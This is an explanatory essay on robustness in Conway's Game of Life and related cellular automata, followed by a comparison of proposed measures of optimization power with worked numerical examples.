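Much of the improvement on larger boards comes from extra room. Toggling any one of 16 cells kills a lone block, and those cells make up 44% of a six-by-six board but only 16% of a ten-by-ten one. A larger board can also hold several objects, and a single toggle seldom removes them all. This is survival in a weak sense, since the pattern that remains is often different from the original.

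Vidunas and Vaicekauskas hoped to find an "immortal" pattern, one that no toggle turns into anything else, or at least a group of patterns that only turn into one another. Apart from the empty board, they found neither. The most resilient of the 30 patterns on the six-by-six board recover from 12 of the 36 toggles. A pattern of slanted bands on the five-by-five board, which can't be reached from a block, recovers from 15 of 25.

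In a 2021 comment on Krakovna and Kumar's post, a Life hobbyist described it as an open question whether any pattern can recover no matter which single cell is toggled. The small boards are weak evidence against such a pattern, because self-repairing machinery of any complexity would never fit into 100 cells. Vidunas and Vaicekauskas still called the existence of immortal patterns the main challenge of their version of Life, and nobody appears to have found one since.

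Some patterns, at the other extreme, cannot recover at all. Conway asked in 1972 whether a still life could have no predecessor except itself (ignoring boards with extra cells that die out). LifeWiki's *Problem*, a list of solved and unsolved questions about Life, credits Ilkka Törmä and Ville Salo with finding one in 2022. Left alone, their pattern lasts forever, but no other arrangement of cells leads to it, so it can never come back once damaged. This persistence without convergence is a good reason not to treat stability alone as a sign of optimization.

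### Absorbing gliders

A glider is a larger but more predictable disturbance than a toggle. Life Lexicon's *Eater* defines an eater as any still life that can interact with certain patterns without permanent damage, and hundreds are known. The block, the first known eater, can consume the beehives that an active pattern called the queen bee leaves behind.

According to *Conway's Game of Life*, the seven-cell eater can absorb gliders, lightweight spaceships and middleweight spaceships, but not heavyweight spaceships. Toggling two cells in the wrong places could therefore turn a ship it can absorb into one it can't.

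Other designs cover more lanes. Eater 2 absorbs gliders on four adjacent lanes. The Highway Robber absorbs gliders on a lane at its edge and lets those on the next lane pass, so a builder can stagger several to make a slanting wall. The wall stops gliders from one direction, but it fails if two arrive too close together on the same lane. Some eaters recover much more slowly than the ordinary one. A complex eater that Dean Hickerson found in 1998 takes 25 generations to recover.

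Nobody has built a pattern that can absorb any single glider from any direction. LifeWiki still lists this as the open "Single-Glider-Proof Object Problem". Checking a candidate would be fairly easy, at least for a still life, because only a limited number of lanes in each of the four diagonal directions cross it and the glider's starting distance makes no difference.

The hobbyist who raised the toggle question sketched a possible solution. A wall around the pattern would collapse into the same debris no matter where a glider hit it, and would send out no gliders. The collapse would trigger machinery inside to rebuild the wall. Several copies in a ring could then protect any other pattern from a single glider. But rebuilding would be so slow that two gliders might get through even if they arrived a million generations apart. If the design worked, it would be a much clearer case of convergence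 than the eater, because many different kinds of damage would lead back to one state.

Conway's "Immovable Object Problem", also from 1972 and also open, is harder still. A solution would be a bounded pattern whose central cell never changes, whatever anyone places outside the boundary. In the terms of the previous section, the set of contexts would include everything that could be placed there.

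Gliders have an easier form of protection, which is their speed. Nothing in Life can spread into empty space faster than a glider travels, so on an otherwise empty board nothing behind a glider can catch up with it. The glider escapes these disturbances rather than resisting them or recovering from them.

### The glider as a self-maintaining unit

We can list every possible state of a pattern's immediate surroundings instead of choosing a few disturbances. Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist, took this approach in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014). He was applying the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's theory of autopoiesis, which describes a living thing as a network of processes that keeps producing its own parts. A glider has no permanent parts, since different cells are live in each generation. It continues as a process in which each arrangement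 of cells produces the next.

Beer divides the possible perturbations into those that destroy the glider and those that do not, then maps how the glider reacts to each one it survives. A ring of 24 cells surrounds the glider's five live cells and the dead cells touching them. Each cell in the ring can be live or dead, which gives 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, possible surroundings.

The same kind of enumeration can be done on paper for a block. The block and its margin of dead cells form a four-by-four square, and the ring around that has 20 cells, so there are 1,048,576 possible rings. The ring is too far away to affect the block's cells in one generation, but it can bring margin cells to life. A margin cell beside the block touches two of its live cells, so it comes alive if exactly one of the three ring cells it touches is live. A corner margin cell touches one live cell of the block, so it comes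 alive if exactly two of the five ring cells it touches are live. Of the possible rings, 15,125, or about 1.4%, cause none of these births.

If we filled the ring by flipping a coin for each cell, the block would keep its shape and margin for one generation about one time in 69. Random cells are a harsh environment, and the test is strict because a block can lose its margin briefly and recover. But a ring that passes the test may still destroy the block a few generations later. Such enumerations measure whether a unit continues from one step to the next. To find out whether it converges on anything, we would have to follow each case until the board settled, and the cells beyond the ring would then matter too.

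### The control question

In 2021 Flint asked how much of a Life board one small region could come to control. Suppose the board is a square 10³⁰ cells on a side. You choose the starting state of a smaller square in one corner, 10²⁰ cells on a side, without seeing the other cells, which start live or dead at random. Can you set up the smaller square so that after 10⁶⁰ generations the whole board looks like a smiley face?

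Flint calls this the control question. It is a question about robustness in which the corner square is the pattern, the random fillings are the contexts, and boards that look like the face are the target set. The square covers only one part in 10²⁰ of the board.

The question needs three qualifications. The board only has to come close to the target, because an exact picture might be a Garden of Eden. The target also has to be fairly simple, because there are far more possible boards than ways to fill the corner, so most boards are out of reach for any given surroundings. Finally, no pattern in the corner can succeed every time. One reader pointed out that the opposite corner might contain the same pattern upside down, with nothing in between. Life's rule is the same in both corners, so the board would always look the same upside down and could never become a smiley face, which lacks that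 symmetry.

Flint therefore asks only for success on most random boards, suggesting 99% in one place and 1% in another. Krakovna and Kumar's definition allows no failures, so it would exclude a corner that failed on even one board in a trillion.

Rivals like the upside-down copy should be extremely rare. A particular arrangement of *n* cells appears at a given place with probability 1/2ⁿ. On a board of 10⁶⁰ cells, we should expect about ten copies of any given 14-by-14 arrangement, but the chance of even one copy of a given 15-by-15 arrangement is about 1 in 50 million. An arrangement that small is very unlikely to be able to control anything.

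One way to show that the answer is yes would be to build an AI in the corner, with sensors to detect what lies outside, a program to plan, and some means of acting. Flint's "AI hypothesis" is the conjecture that any pattern that comes to control a region much larger than itself does so through recognizably AI-like perception, cognition and action. Flint requires control to include the ability to produce an arbitrary simple shape, in order to exclude exploding stars.

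A commenter called itaibn0 thought Life was too monotonous for this to be true. A random board soon settles into ash, which is statistically much the same everywhere, so a method that clears one patch should clear the rest. Finding the method might take great intelligence, but the designer could then write it into the starting pattern as a fixed routine. If ash can't be cleared at all, intelligence wouldn't help the pattern. Flint replied that matter in our universe is also spread almost evenly, yet rearranging it into a chosen form still seems to require something like an AI. Itaibn0 answered that our universe is even only at the largest scales. Between atoms and clusters of galaxies there are planets, rivers and raindrops, and intelligence is useful for dealing with that variety. Ash has small debris and is uniform at large scales, with little structure at the scales in between.

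I find this persuasive for Life. A similar objection is that the builder of the corner square knows Life's rule and the odds for every cell in advance, but we usually expect an AI to cope with things its designers didn't know. A world filled by a process less predictable than coin flips would be a better test of the hypothesis.

Richard Ngo brought up trees and bacteria, which started small and have radically reshaped the Earth. Flint accepted them as examples of the same phenomenon and said that a robot able to gather resources and reproduce as well as a bacterium would deserve to be called an AI. Ngo considered this a highly nonstandard use of "AI". Flint said that the idea had nearly been called the "life hypothesis", with "life-like" in place of "AI-like", but worried that this might be vague or circular. If "AI" includes bacteria, the hypothesis no longer implies that a solution must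 be intelligent, which was the interesting part of it.

### Clearing ash

Any solution to the control question would first have to remove the ash. This is hard because the only way to examine something in Life is to hit it. A glider fired into ash disturbs whatever it hits, often creates more debris, and may send gliders back toward the machine that fired it. One commenter concluded that clearing a large area was probably impossible. Others were more hopeful because Life's rule isn't reversible, so the information in the ash can be erased rather than moved elsewhere.

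Years before Flint's post, itaibn0 had tried it, posting as itaibn in the Life forum thread *Life inside the game of life*. The idea came from an accident in which a glider gun survived an explosion and its gliders gradually cut a path through the debris. To repeat this on purpose, itaibn filled long diagonal strips with random cells, let them settle, and fired gliders from a fixed point at regular intervals.

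Sending a glider every 200 or 1,000 generations seemed to work, but intervals of 30 and 100 did not, and odd-numbered intervals also appeared to fail. Some paths reached 10,000 cells. With a glider every 200 generations, the path needed about 20 gliders on average to grow by one cell, so reaching that length would take about 200,000 gliders and 40 million generations. Paths also grew or shrank by hundreds of cells by chance. Itaibn used no statistical tests and was cautious about the details.

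Some debris blocked the stream. Collisions can build a "crystal", a regular pattern that grows back toward the source of the gliders, though these usually broke up eventually. Eaters, which are patterns that absorb gliders, were a worse problem. For example, a beacon, a common oscillator made of two touching blocks, can absorb any stream of gliders that arrives at a fixed interval. The paths were also only one lane wide. Further trials in January 2015 showed that alternating between two neighboring lanes, a thousand gliders at a time, did not widen them, although it had seemed to at first.

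Another participant in the thread doubted that any foolproof method existed, and pointed out that a self-copying machine wouldn't need one. Suppose each attempt to clear a site either produces a new copy or ends in an explosion that destroys the machine. If fewer than half the attempts fail, the number of machines still grows on average. The participant also suggested testing a site with small sparks that would each send back a glider if the site was empty. Certain debris could also cause a glider to be sent back, so some machines would start building on occupied sites and be destroyed.

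In 2021 Dave Greene, an experienced builder of Life patterns, reported considerable progress since Flint's post and thought that a slow smiley-face builder with a success rate above 99% might well be possible. Hobbyists are still looking for the right tools. In the summer of 2026, someone searching for groups of spaceships that clear ash reported in another forum thread, *Construction Challenges and Ideas*, that a block can absorb a lightweight and a middleweight spaceship arriving together. The reaction doesn't clear ash, but it showed something new about the robustness of blocks, and several others promptly used it to make ever smaller oscillators.

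So far, the experiments show convergence only along narrow strips. A path counts as cleared when gliders pass through it freely, and this happened for many random arrangements of debris, without sensors or planning. This mildly supports itaibn0's side of the argument. Clearing an area wide enough to build in would support it much more strongly.

### Choosing the rule as well as the pattern

Some of this fragility is due to Life's rule. *Simulation of Gacs' Automaton* (2024) describes cellular automata such as Life as generally vulnerable to noise and contrasts them with Péter Gács's one-dimensional automaton, which continually regenerates its own structure by simulating itself. The article says it can withstand any degree of noise, but there must be a limit, since nothing could persist if every cell were reset at random at each step. Within that limit, its rule repairs damage, whereas builders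 in Life have to assemble repair mechanisms from gliders and blocks.

Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues used machine learning to find rules that repair a chosen picture. In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (2020), each cell holds 16 numbers instead of being live or dead. Four give its color and opacity, and the rest have no assigned meaning. A small neural network with about 8,000 adjustable parameters, the same for every cell, uses the cell's own numbers and information about its neighbors to calculate how the cell should change. At each step, a random half of the cells update.

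Training started with a single seed cell and ran the automaton for 64 to 96 steps. It then compared the result with a target picture, such as a lizard emoji, and adjusted the network to reduce the difference. This produced lizards, but many decayed or grew out of control when the automaton ran for longer. The network had learned to pass through the target at the right moment. In Krakovna and Kumar's terms, it achieved the target without fixing it.

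To make the lizard last, Mordvintsev and colleagues kept a pool of finished patterns and often started training from these instead of the seed. The network then had to learn to preserve good lizards and correct poor ones. In a further version, they erased random circular patches from some of the patterns before training continued. Automata trained this way regrew large missing pieces. Because they returned to the same picture, they are a much clearer case of convergence than anything yet built in Life. However, the demonstrations were mostly visual and didn't include a success rate for each kind of damage.

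It is less clear whether to attribute the recovery to the pattern or to the rule. In Life, a builder chooses a pattern under a fixed rule, whereas here training produced the rule, as Flint pointed out when a reader raised the comparison. Under Krakovna and Kumar's definition, the lizard would be the robust pattern, but this rule was trained to turn almost any state used in training into a lizard, including a single cell. The whole automaton is an optimizing system with a small target set, and the lizard is the state it ends up in.

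### Creatures that survive obstacles

Lenia, which Bert Chan developed as a continuous relative of Life, allows a less specific target. Each cell has a value between 0 and 1. At every step, the rule takes a weighted average over a wide neighborhood and uses it to raise or lower the cell's value slightly:

*A* → *A* + *dt* × *G*(*K* ∗ *A*), cut off at 0 and 1

*A* is the grid of values, *K* ∗ *A* is the grid of weighted averages, *G* converts each average into growth or decay, and *dt* is the step size. Many Lenia rules support smooth blobs that glide across the grid. Because each step makes only small changes, damage to a few cells has time to fade before it spreads. One reader of Flint's post suggested that Lenia is a better place than Life to look for patterns that can act on their surroundings.

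Most moving patterns found in Lenia by hand or by random search were still easy to destroy. Gautier Hamon and colleagues, including Chan, searched for sturdier ones in *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (2024). They added obstacles to the grid that cause any part of a pattern that touches them to decay, then searched for rules and starting patterns together.

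Their program generates varied goals, each requiring a compact pattern to be at a certain place after a certain time. For each goal, it takes the earlier attempt that came closest and improves it by gradient descent, with obstacles placed at random. The goals become more distant as the search succeeds, so the patterns have to get past more obstacles to reach them. Searching for variety helps because a direct search for a fast, sturdy pattern tends to get stuck on patterns that die or fill the whole grid.

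Hamon and colleagues then tested the creatures under conditions that the search hadn't used, such as new arrangements of obstacles, random failures of cells to update, and changes in the creatures' size. A creature passed if it held together and kept moving. Many passed, including some that an obstacle had badly deformed.

After a collision in these tests, a creature returns to roughly its old shape, so the set of intact creatures, in any position and orientation, acts as an attractor. But a creature deflected by an obstacle does not tend to return to its former course, nor does it steer back toward the places that the search rewarded patterns for reaching. In that respect it is like Flint's satellite, although it can recover from damage that would destroy a glider.

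## Measuring how small the target is

A system that reaches its target from many starting points has achieved more if the target is small. Krakovna and Kumar found no satisfactory way to measure the size of a target set in Life. *Measuring Optimization Power* avoids this problem by using the probability of an equally good result without any optimization.

To apply the measure, we rank the possible outcomes from worst to best and give each one a probability. These probabilities form the default distribution, which describes what would happen in the absence of the optimization we want to measure. If the system reaches outcome *x*, its optimization power in bits is

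OP(*x*) = −log₂ P(an outcome that ranks at least as high as *x*)

A probability of ½ gives one bit, ¼ gives two, and each further halving adds another. A one-in-a-million result scores about 19.9 bits. Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because most optimized results are far less likely than that. For example, randomly shuffling the letters of a book would take far more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

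Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* calls the same quantity "absolute optimization" and applies it to the states of a dynamical system. Measuring it requires a state ordering, in which any two states either tie or one ranks higher. The ordering doesn't have to exist in anyone's mind. For a ball in a valley, positions nearer the bottom rank higher, even though the ball has no preferences.

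An ordering can also describe goals that a target set can't. Ngo's traveler, who wants to go as fast as possible, has no final speed to aim for, but we can still rank speeds. Altair's *Draft: Inferring minimizers* contrasts two orderings of the integers. The usual order has no end in either direction, while an order by distance from zero has an end at zero.

### Two worked cases

Suppose a system has eight equally likely states, ranked from worst to best with no ties. The worst state scores 0 bits because all eight states are at least as good. The second worst scores log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits. The fifth scores 1 bit because half the states are at least as good, the seventh scores 2 bits, and the best scores 3 bits.

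Three flips of a fair coin also have eight equally likely results, but if we rank them by the number of heads, many of them tie:

| Heads | Results | Chance of at least this many | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |

The third head therefore adds 2 bits, while the second adds only 0.81. Altair calls such differences "relative optimization". If *P*(*x*) is the default probability of doing at least as well as *x*, moving from state *x* to state *y* scores log₂(*P*(*x*)/*P*(*y*)). Staying at the same rank scores zero, and moving down gives a negative score.

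Relative optimization also avoids a problem with the zero point. Under absolute optimization, the worst state scores zero and every better one scores more, so a system that nobody is optimizing still gets a positive score on average. For three fair coins, the average is 0.82 bits. Altair suspects an average state should score zero, and compares absolute optimization to voltage, where only the difference between two points matters.

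### Choosing the probabilities

The score for the same three heads depends on the default distribution. If each coin normally lands heads 90% of the time, three heads score 0.46 bits. If each normally lands heads 10% of the time, they score about 10 bits. The score also changes if we describe the states differently. If we record only the number of heads and treat the four possible numbers as equally likely, three heads score 2 bits instead of 3.

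*How to measure optimisation power* quotes a wiki entry that describes a one-in-a-million solution as one that would take a million random tries to match. Altair asks what counts as a random try. The answer is fairly obvious for coin flips, but harder for a rocket built to carry samples from another planet to Earth. We could treat every position in the space around the two planets as equally likely, or consider only outcomes that release the energy in the rocket's fuel, or only orbits that have that energy and pass through the launch site. The rocket's arrival becomes less surprising as we assume more about the rocket.

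Treating all outcomes as equally likely isn't a safe way to avoid choosing a probability distribution. A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined a ranking in which the best outcome is that the laws of physics continue to hold, followed by a huge number of outcomes in which they break in different ways. If we weight every outcome equally, anything that obeys the laws of physics counts as a superb optimizer.

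### Is optimization a fact about the observer?

Because the measure depends on which probabilities are chosen, one objection is that nothing would be an optimizer to someone who knew everything. Altair replied that the measure isn't the definition, and also that the objection uses the wrong probabilities. The measure is how surprised we would be by the result if we believed that no optimization process was present. Learning that there is one makes the result less surprising to us, but doesn't change how surprising it would be under that belief.

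Another participant illustrated this with a room-tidying robot. Suppose we give the room only a 1 in 2,048 chance of ending up tidy without the robot. If the robot tidies it, the score is 11 bits. Becoming even more confident that the room would otherwise stay untidy would raise the score, so knowledge doesn't always make optimization disappear.

A critic answered that the world goes only one way, so if we know the robot tidies the room, the untidy room exists only in our imagination, and a measure that depends on it still describes our minds. The first participant suggested replacing imagination with a controlled experiment, in which we set up the same room twice, once with the robot and once without, and record what happens each time.

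The experiment works well for the robot, because two people who ran it would get the same frequencies whatever they believed beforehand. It works less well for the ball in the valley, because if we removed the valley we would have to choose a landscape to replace it, and a plain and a hilltop would give different results. The critic thought that finding the right default distribution was essentially the whole problem.

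*Meaning and Agency*, in a passage a reader quotes under *Optimisation Measures*, explains why we can't simply measure optimization against our actual beliefs. A visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport can't predict the turns but does expect to arrive. To measure the friend's optimization power, the visitor has to forget only that the friend is heading for the airport, and imagine the friend turning at random. That requires knowing what to forget, so the measure works better for checking a suspected agent than for finding one.

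Altair hopes to avoid relying on an observer by using Kolmogorov complexity, as Daniel C does for entropy. An ice cube has lower complexity than the same amount of liquid water, whatever anyone believes about it. Altair proposes that a system is objectively being optimized if the complexity of its state is falling, though Altair was still working through the mathematics.

Reversible physics limits this idea. Under a reversible rule, a program can recover the starting state by generating the present state and running the rule backward. The starting state therefore can't be much more complex than the present one, apart from the information needed to specify the rule and the number of steps. The complexity of a complete closed system can hardly fall, so we again have to choose which part to measure. Low complexity is also a poor match for many goals. A house is more complex than an empty lot,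 so demolishing a house and clearing the site would score better than building one.

### Bits as evidence, and bits as effort

Yudkowsky also treats a high score as strong evidence that an optimizer was at work. One reader thought this repeated a mistake people make with p-values. We should compare how likely the actual outcome is with and without an optimizer, but the chance of doing at least that well by luck doesn't tell us how likely the outcome is with one. If we know that any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though an outcome at least that good would happen by luck only once in 1,024 tries. The objection is correct, but it affects only what we can infer from a score and doesn't change the score itself.

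Other readers wanted the measure to reflect difficulty. One imagined two buttons side by side, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but by this measure pressing the first shows far more optimization power. Another reader complained that the measure ignores how many attempts a process needs.

An example from the comments on Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) shows that equally small targets can take different amounts of physical work to reach. Someone has to put ten heavy rocks in a wall with ten rows of ten cubbyholes. A full bottom row, a full top row and a full left column are each one arrangement out of about 17 trillion, or 44 bits if all arrangements are equally likely. But filling the top row takes much more lifting. Wentworth replied that the lifting matters because the energy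 could have served other goals, which a fuller accounting would include.

Yudkowsky answered that effort depends on who is searching. A program can now play perfect checkers from the opening position as mechanically as water runs downhill. If a process lost its optimization power once it became easy to calculate, playing checkers would no longer require optimization power. Yudkowsky proposed treating impressiveness as a separate and more complicated idea. This seems right, though a system may score high because it had a convenient button to press.

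### What a ranking leaves out

A ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 10 to someone. Reaching the middle outcome scores log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits. The score would be the same if that outcome were worth 9, even though it would then be almost as good as the best.

This doesn't trouble Altair, who thinks that agents need a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, but that optimization needs only an ordering. Suppose the states A, B, C, D and E run from worst to best, and an agent has to choose between two gambles:

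- a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D;
- a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E.

The ranking doesn't determine which gamble is better, because that depends on how much better E is than D and how much worse A is than B. A program that follows a slope downhill never has to choose between gambles, and Altair usually works with deterministic systems, where there are none.

*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) replies that most interesting environments are unpredictable in practice, so we need to compare gambles after all. We could score each state in bits and take averages, but the post points out that this turns the ranking into a numerical value for the agent to maximize. Those values depend on the default distribution. If all five states are equally likely by default, the first gamble averages 1.02 bits and the second 1.39. If instead A has a 50% chance, E has 47%,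 and the others have 1% each, the first averages 1.04 bits and the second 0.65. Changing the default probabilities therefore reverses which gamble scores higher, even though the ranking of the states stays the same.

Even without chance, an ordering of states doesn't determine when to compare them. One system may improve steadily while another gets worse before ending up higher. The post considers requiring every state to be at least as good as the last, but this would exclude systems that accept a temporary loss for a later gain. Altair would judge only the later state, which allows for temporary losses, but someone must still choose when to judge it. According to Dovetail's *Order-theoretic optimization*, an ordering can show whether a trajectory is rising, but comparing how strongly two trajectories optimize usually takes additional structure, such as probabilities or utilities.

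### Trying to add utilities

Utilities have no natural zero or unit. If someone is indifferent between a sure outcome and a gamble, they are still indifferent after we add 5 to every utility or double them all. A measure of optimization shouldn't change when we do this either.

Altair's first attempt, in *Mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012), had this problem. It divided the rate at which expected utility was rising by the expected utility itself. If expected utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the gain is half the starting value. If we add 1 to every utility, the same gain is only a sixth of the starting value.

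In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried measuring each outcome's utility relative to that of the worst outcome. They then took the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached, and converted this share to bits. Shifting or rescaling the utilities doesn't change the share.

The resulting scores are strange because reaching the best outcome scores higher when it is barely better than the next one. With equally likely outcomes worth 0, 1 and 10, the best one supplies 10/11 of the total, so reaching it scores only 0.14 bits. If the middle outcome is worth 9 instead, the best supplies 10/19 and scores 0.93 bits. The middle outcome scores zero in both cases, because the worst outcome contributes nothing to the total.

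MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel rejected the measure for a different reason: it depends on the worst outcome even if that outcome can't happen. They wrote that adding an impossible outcome with an enormous negative utility would make the score arbitrarily low, but doing so actually raises the score to Yudkowsky's original figure. If we add an impossible outcome worth −1,000,000, the other three are all about a million units above the worst, so each supplies about a third of the total, and reaching the best scores 1.58 bits. The objection still holds, since an impossible outcome shouldn't affect the score.

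One commenter suggested replacing bits with the number of standard deviations by which expected utility has risen above its default value. Shifting or rescaling the utility function doesn't change this measure, and neither does adding impossible outcomes. It fails only when every outcome that can happen by default has the same utility, because the standard deviation is then zero.

### Utility as description length

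Wentworth also connects utilities to bits through codes. A good code gives common things short descriptions, as Morse code does with the letter E. If a model gives outcome *x* the probability *m*(*x*), the most efficient code for that model uses −log₂ *m*(*x*) bits to describe it. For example, if a model assigns a higher probability to a building site with a house than to one with a pile of lumber, the site with the house has a shorter description, so a crew shortens the site's description by building the house.

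We can construct such a model from any utility function *u* on a finite set of outcomes. Let

*m*(*x*) = 2^*u*(*x*) / *Z*

where *Z* is the sum of 2^*u* over all the outcomes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The description of *x* then takes log₂ *Z* − *u*(*x*) bits. Since log₂ *Z* is the same for every outcome, each extra unit of utility shortens the description by one bit. Maximizing expected utility is therefore equivalent to minimizing the expected length of the description.

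For outcomes with utilities 0 and 1, *Z* is 3 and the descriptions take 1.58 and 0.58 bits. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the average is 1.08 bits. Raising the chance of the better one to ¾ lowers the average by 0.25 bits, to 0.83, and raises expected utility by 0.25. If we rescale the utilities to 0 and 10, the same change in probability lowers the average by 2.5 bits, although the system and its preferences are the same.

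MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel therefore conclude that the equivalence holds but doesn't provide a useful measure of optimization in bits. Wentworth acknowledges the same freedom in his post, which derives a family of models from each utility function, one for every positive scaling factor.

Wentworth was mainly interested in what the equivalence implies about goals. The expected description length is the sum of the unpredictability of the actual outcomes and the mismatch between their probabilities and the model's. If the unpredictability is fixed, the system minimizes this sum by making the world resemble the model as closely as possible. If it isn't fixed, the system can reduce the sum further by always producing the model's most likely outcome. In the two-outcome example, matching the model's probabilities of ⅓ and ⅔ gives an average of 0.92 bits, while always producing the more likely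 outcome gives 0.58.

### Six conditions and what follows from them

After these failures, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Optimisation Measures*, wrote down what they wanted from a measure. Call the default distribution *p* and the distribution that the system achieves *q*. The score should depend on *p*, *q* and the utility function *u*, and meet six formal conditions:

1. **Continuity:** small changes in *p*, *q* or *u* never make the score jump.
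2. **Scaling:** multiplying all utilities by the same positive number doesn't change the score.
3. **Translation:** adding the same number to all utilities doesn't change the score.
4. **Zero for no gain:** the score is zero if *q* has the same expected utility as *p*.
5. **Strict monotonicity:** a higher expected utility always gets a higher score.
6. **Convex-linearity:** if *q* is a mixture of two distributions, its score is the same mixture of their scores.

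The sixth condition means that each outcome has its own score, and the score of *q* is the average of those scores. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted this because information theory works the same way. Each message carries some amount of information, and entropy is the average amount. They added an informal seventh condition, that the measure should be "interesting and not weird", and in particular shouldn't just repeat expected utility.

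Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over *q*, meets only conditions 2, 3 and 6. It violates continuity. Suppose two outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities of 0.999 and 1. Reaching the better one scores 1 bit, but the score drops to zero if the other's utility rises to 1. The measure also violates strict monotonicity. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. Always getting the middle one scores 0.58 bits, while an even gamble between the worst and the best scores 0.79, although its expected utility is only 2, compared with 3 for the middle outcome. The gamble also outscores the default, which scores 0.72 bits with an expected utility of 2.33.

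The main result is that a measure meets all six conditions only if it has the form

score = *k* × (expected utility under *q* − expected utility under *p*)

Here *k* is a positive number that may depend on *p* and *u*, but not on *q*. It must vary continuously, stay the same when we add the same constant to every utility, and halve when we double the utilities.

The proof can be sketched in four steps:

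1. By convex-linearity, the score of *q* is the average of a score *f*(*x*) for each outcome *x*.
2. By scaling and translation, *f* stays the same when we shift or rescale the utilities.
3. By strict monotonicity, the average of *f* has to rank distributions in the same order as expected utility. Suppose an outcome's utility lies 70% of the way from the worst to the best. It has the same expected utility as a gamble with a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst, so its score must also equal the gamble's. If the scores differed, we could slightly worsen whichever had the higher score, and it would still score higher despite having a lower expected utility. Every outcome's score is therefore 70%, or whatever its percentage is, of the way from the lowest score to the highest, which means that *f* = *ku* + *b* for some positive *k* and some *b*.
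4. The default must score zero, so *b* is −*k* times the default expected utility. Substituting this gives the formula.

In the other direction, we can check directly that any formula of this kind meets the six conditions.

The result needs an exception for utility functions that value all outcomes equally. Suppose some improvement scores 1, and we multiply the utilities by smaller and smaller positive numbers. The scaling condition keeps the score at 1, but continuity requires it to approach zero, the score when all outcomes have equal utility. The example in the post also needs a restriction. It sets *k* to 1/(*u*(*x*₁) − *u*(*x*₂)) for two fixed outcomes, which works only for people who prefer *x*₁. Improvements get negative scores for anyone who prefers *x*₂. Dividing by the difference between the best and worst utilities avoids this.

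This is strictly a restriction, although the title describes it as an impossibility result. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel allow that a clever choice of *k* might still produce something interesting, and the proposal to count standard deviations is one such choice. However, no choice of *k* changes how two actions compare when they serve the same goal from the same default. If one raises expected utility by twice as much as the other, it scores twice as much, whatever *k* is. A new measure could differ only in how it compares different goals or different defaults.

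A reader questioned the fourth and fifth conditions with the example of someone who wants money and could either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, it scores higher under strict monotonicity, although the robbery is surely harder to pull off. The reply was that we may want to credit only useful optimization.

### The least disturbance that would do as well

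Scott Garrabrant, another researcher in agent foundations, proposed a measure that gives up convex-linearity. It measures the smallest change to the default distribution that would produce at least as much expected utility as the system achieved. Causing great upheaval doesn't raise a system's score if a smaller change would have done as well.

The measure needs a way to compare distributions, and MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a candidate distribution *r* and the default *p*, this is

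*D*(*r*, *p*) = the sum over all outcomes of *r*(*x*) log₂(*r*(*x*)/*p*(*x*))

*D*(*r*, *p*) is zero when the distributions *r* and *p* are identical and positive otherwise. Garrabrant's score is the lowest value of *D*(*r*, *p*) among all distributions *r* that do at least as well as *q*.

The divergence isn't symmetrical, so the order of *p* and *r* affects the score. The post puts *p* first, which gives a system that is certain to get the best outcome an infinite score unless the default was also certain to get it. Putting *r* first, as here, gives that system the same number of bits as Yudkowsky's measure, but the score is infinite if the improvement requires an outcome that the default rules out.

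With outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4, always getting the middle one is a change of 1.58 bits, but it scores only about 0.12 bits because a shift of that size toward the two better outcomes would also raise expected utility to 3. The even gamble between the worst and the best, which scored higher on Yudkowsky's measure, lowers expected utility. When expected utility falls, the score is minus the smallest change that would bring it back to its default level, here about −0.02 bits.

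MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel state that the measure, with *p* first, meets the first five conditions. They work through the proof of strict monotonicity only for results at least as good as the default, and say the case of worse results is similar. In the first case, mixing a little of the default into the best candidate brings it closer to the default and makes it only slightly worse, so a slightly less ambitious result requires less change. The same argument works with *r* first, as long as the scores are finite.

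However, strict monotonicity can fail between two results that are both worse than the default, because the score then depends on all of *q*, not just its expected utility. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 2, and the default has an expected utility of 1.5. A system that gets the middle outcome 98% of the time, and each of the others 1% of the time, has an expected utility of 1 and scores about −2.3 bits. Another system gets the worst outcome 50.5% of the time, the middle one 1% and the best 48.5%. Its expected utility is slightly lower, at 0.98, but it scores about −0.2 bits because a modest shift in probability from the worst outcome to the best would raise its expected utility to the default's. In the post's order, the scores are about −0.9 and −0.2 bits, so the worse result still scores higher.

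The simplest example has two outcomes, worth 0 and 1, that are equally likely by default. The system raises the chance of the better one to ¾. The closest distribution that does as well is the achieved one, so Garrabrant's score is

¼ log₂(¼ ÷ ½) + ¾ log₂(¾ ÷ ½) ≈ −0.25 + 0.44 = 0.19 bits

(Putting *p* first would give 0.21.) The other measures disagree about this case:

| Measure | Default | Achieved | Achieved, if we double the utilities |
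|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, averaged | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Share of utility above the worst outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Altair's 2012 formula, for a single step | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wentworth, bits saved | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviations gained | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Garrabrant | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

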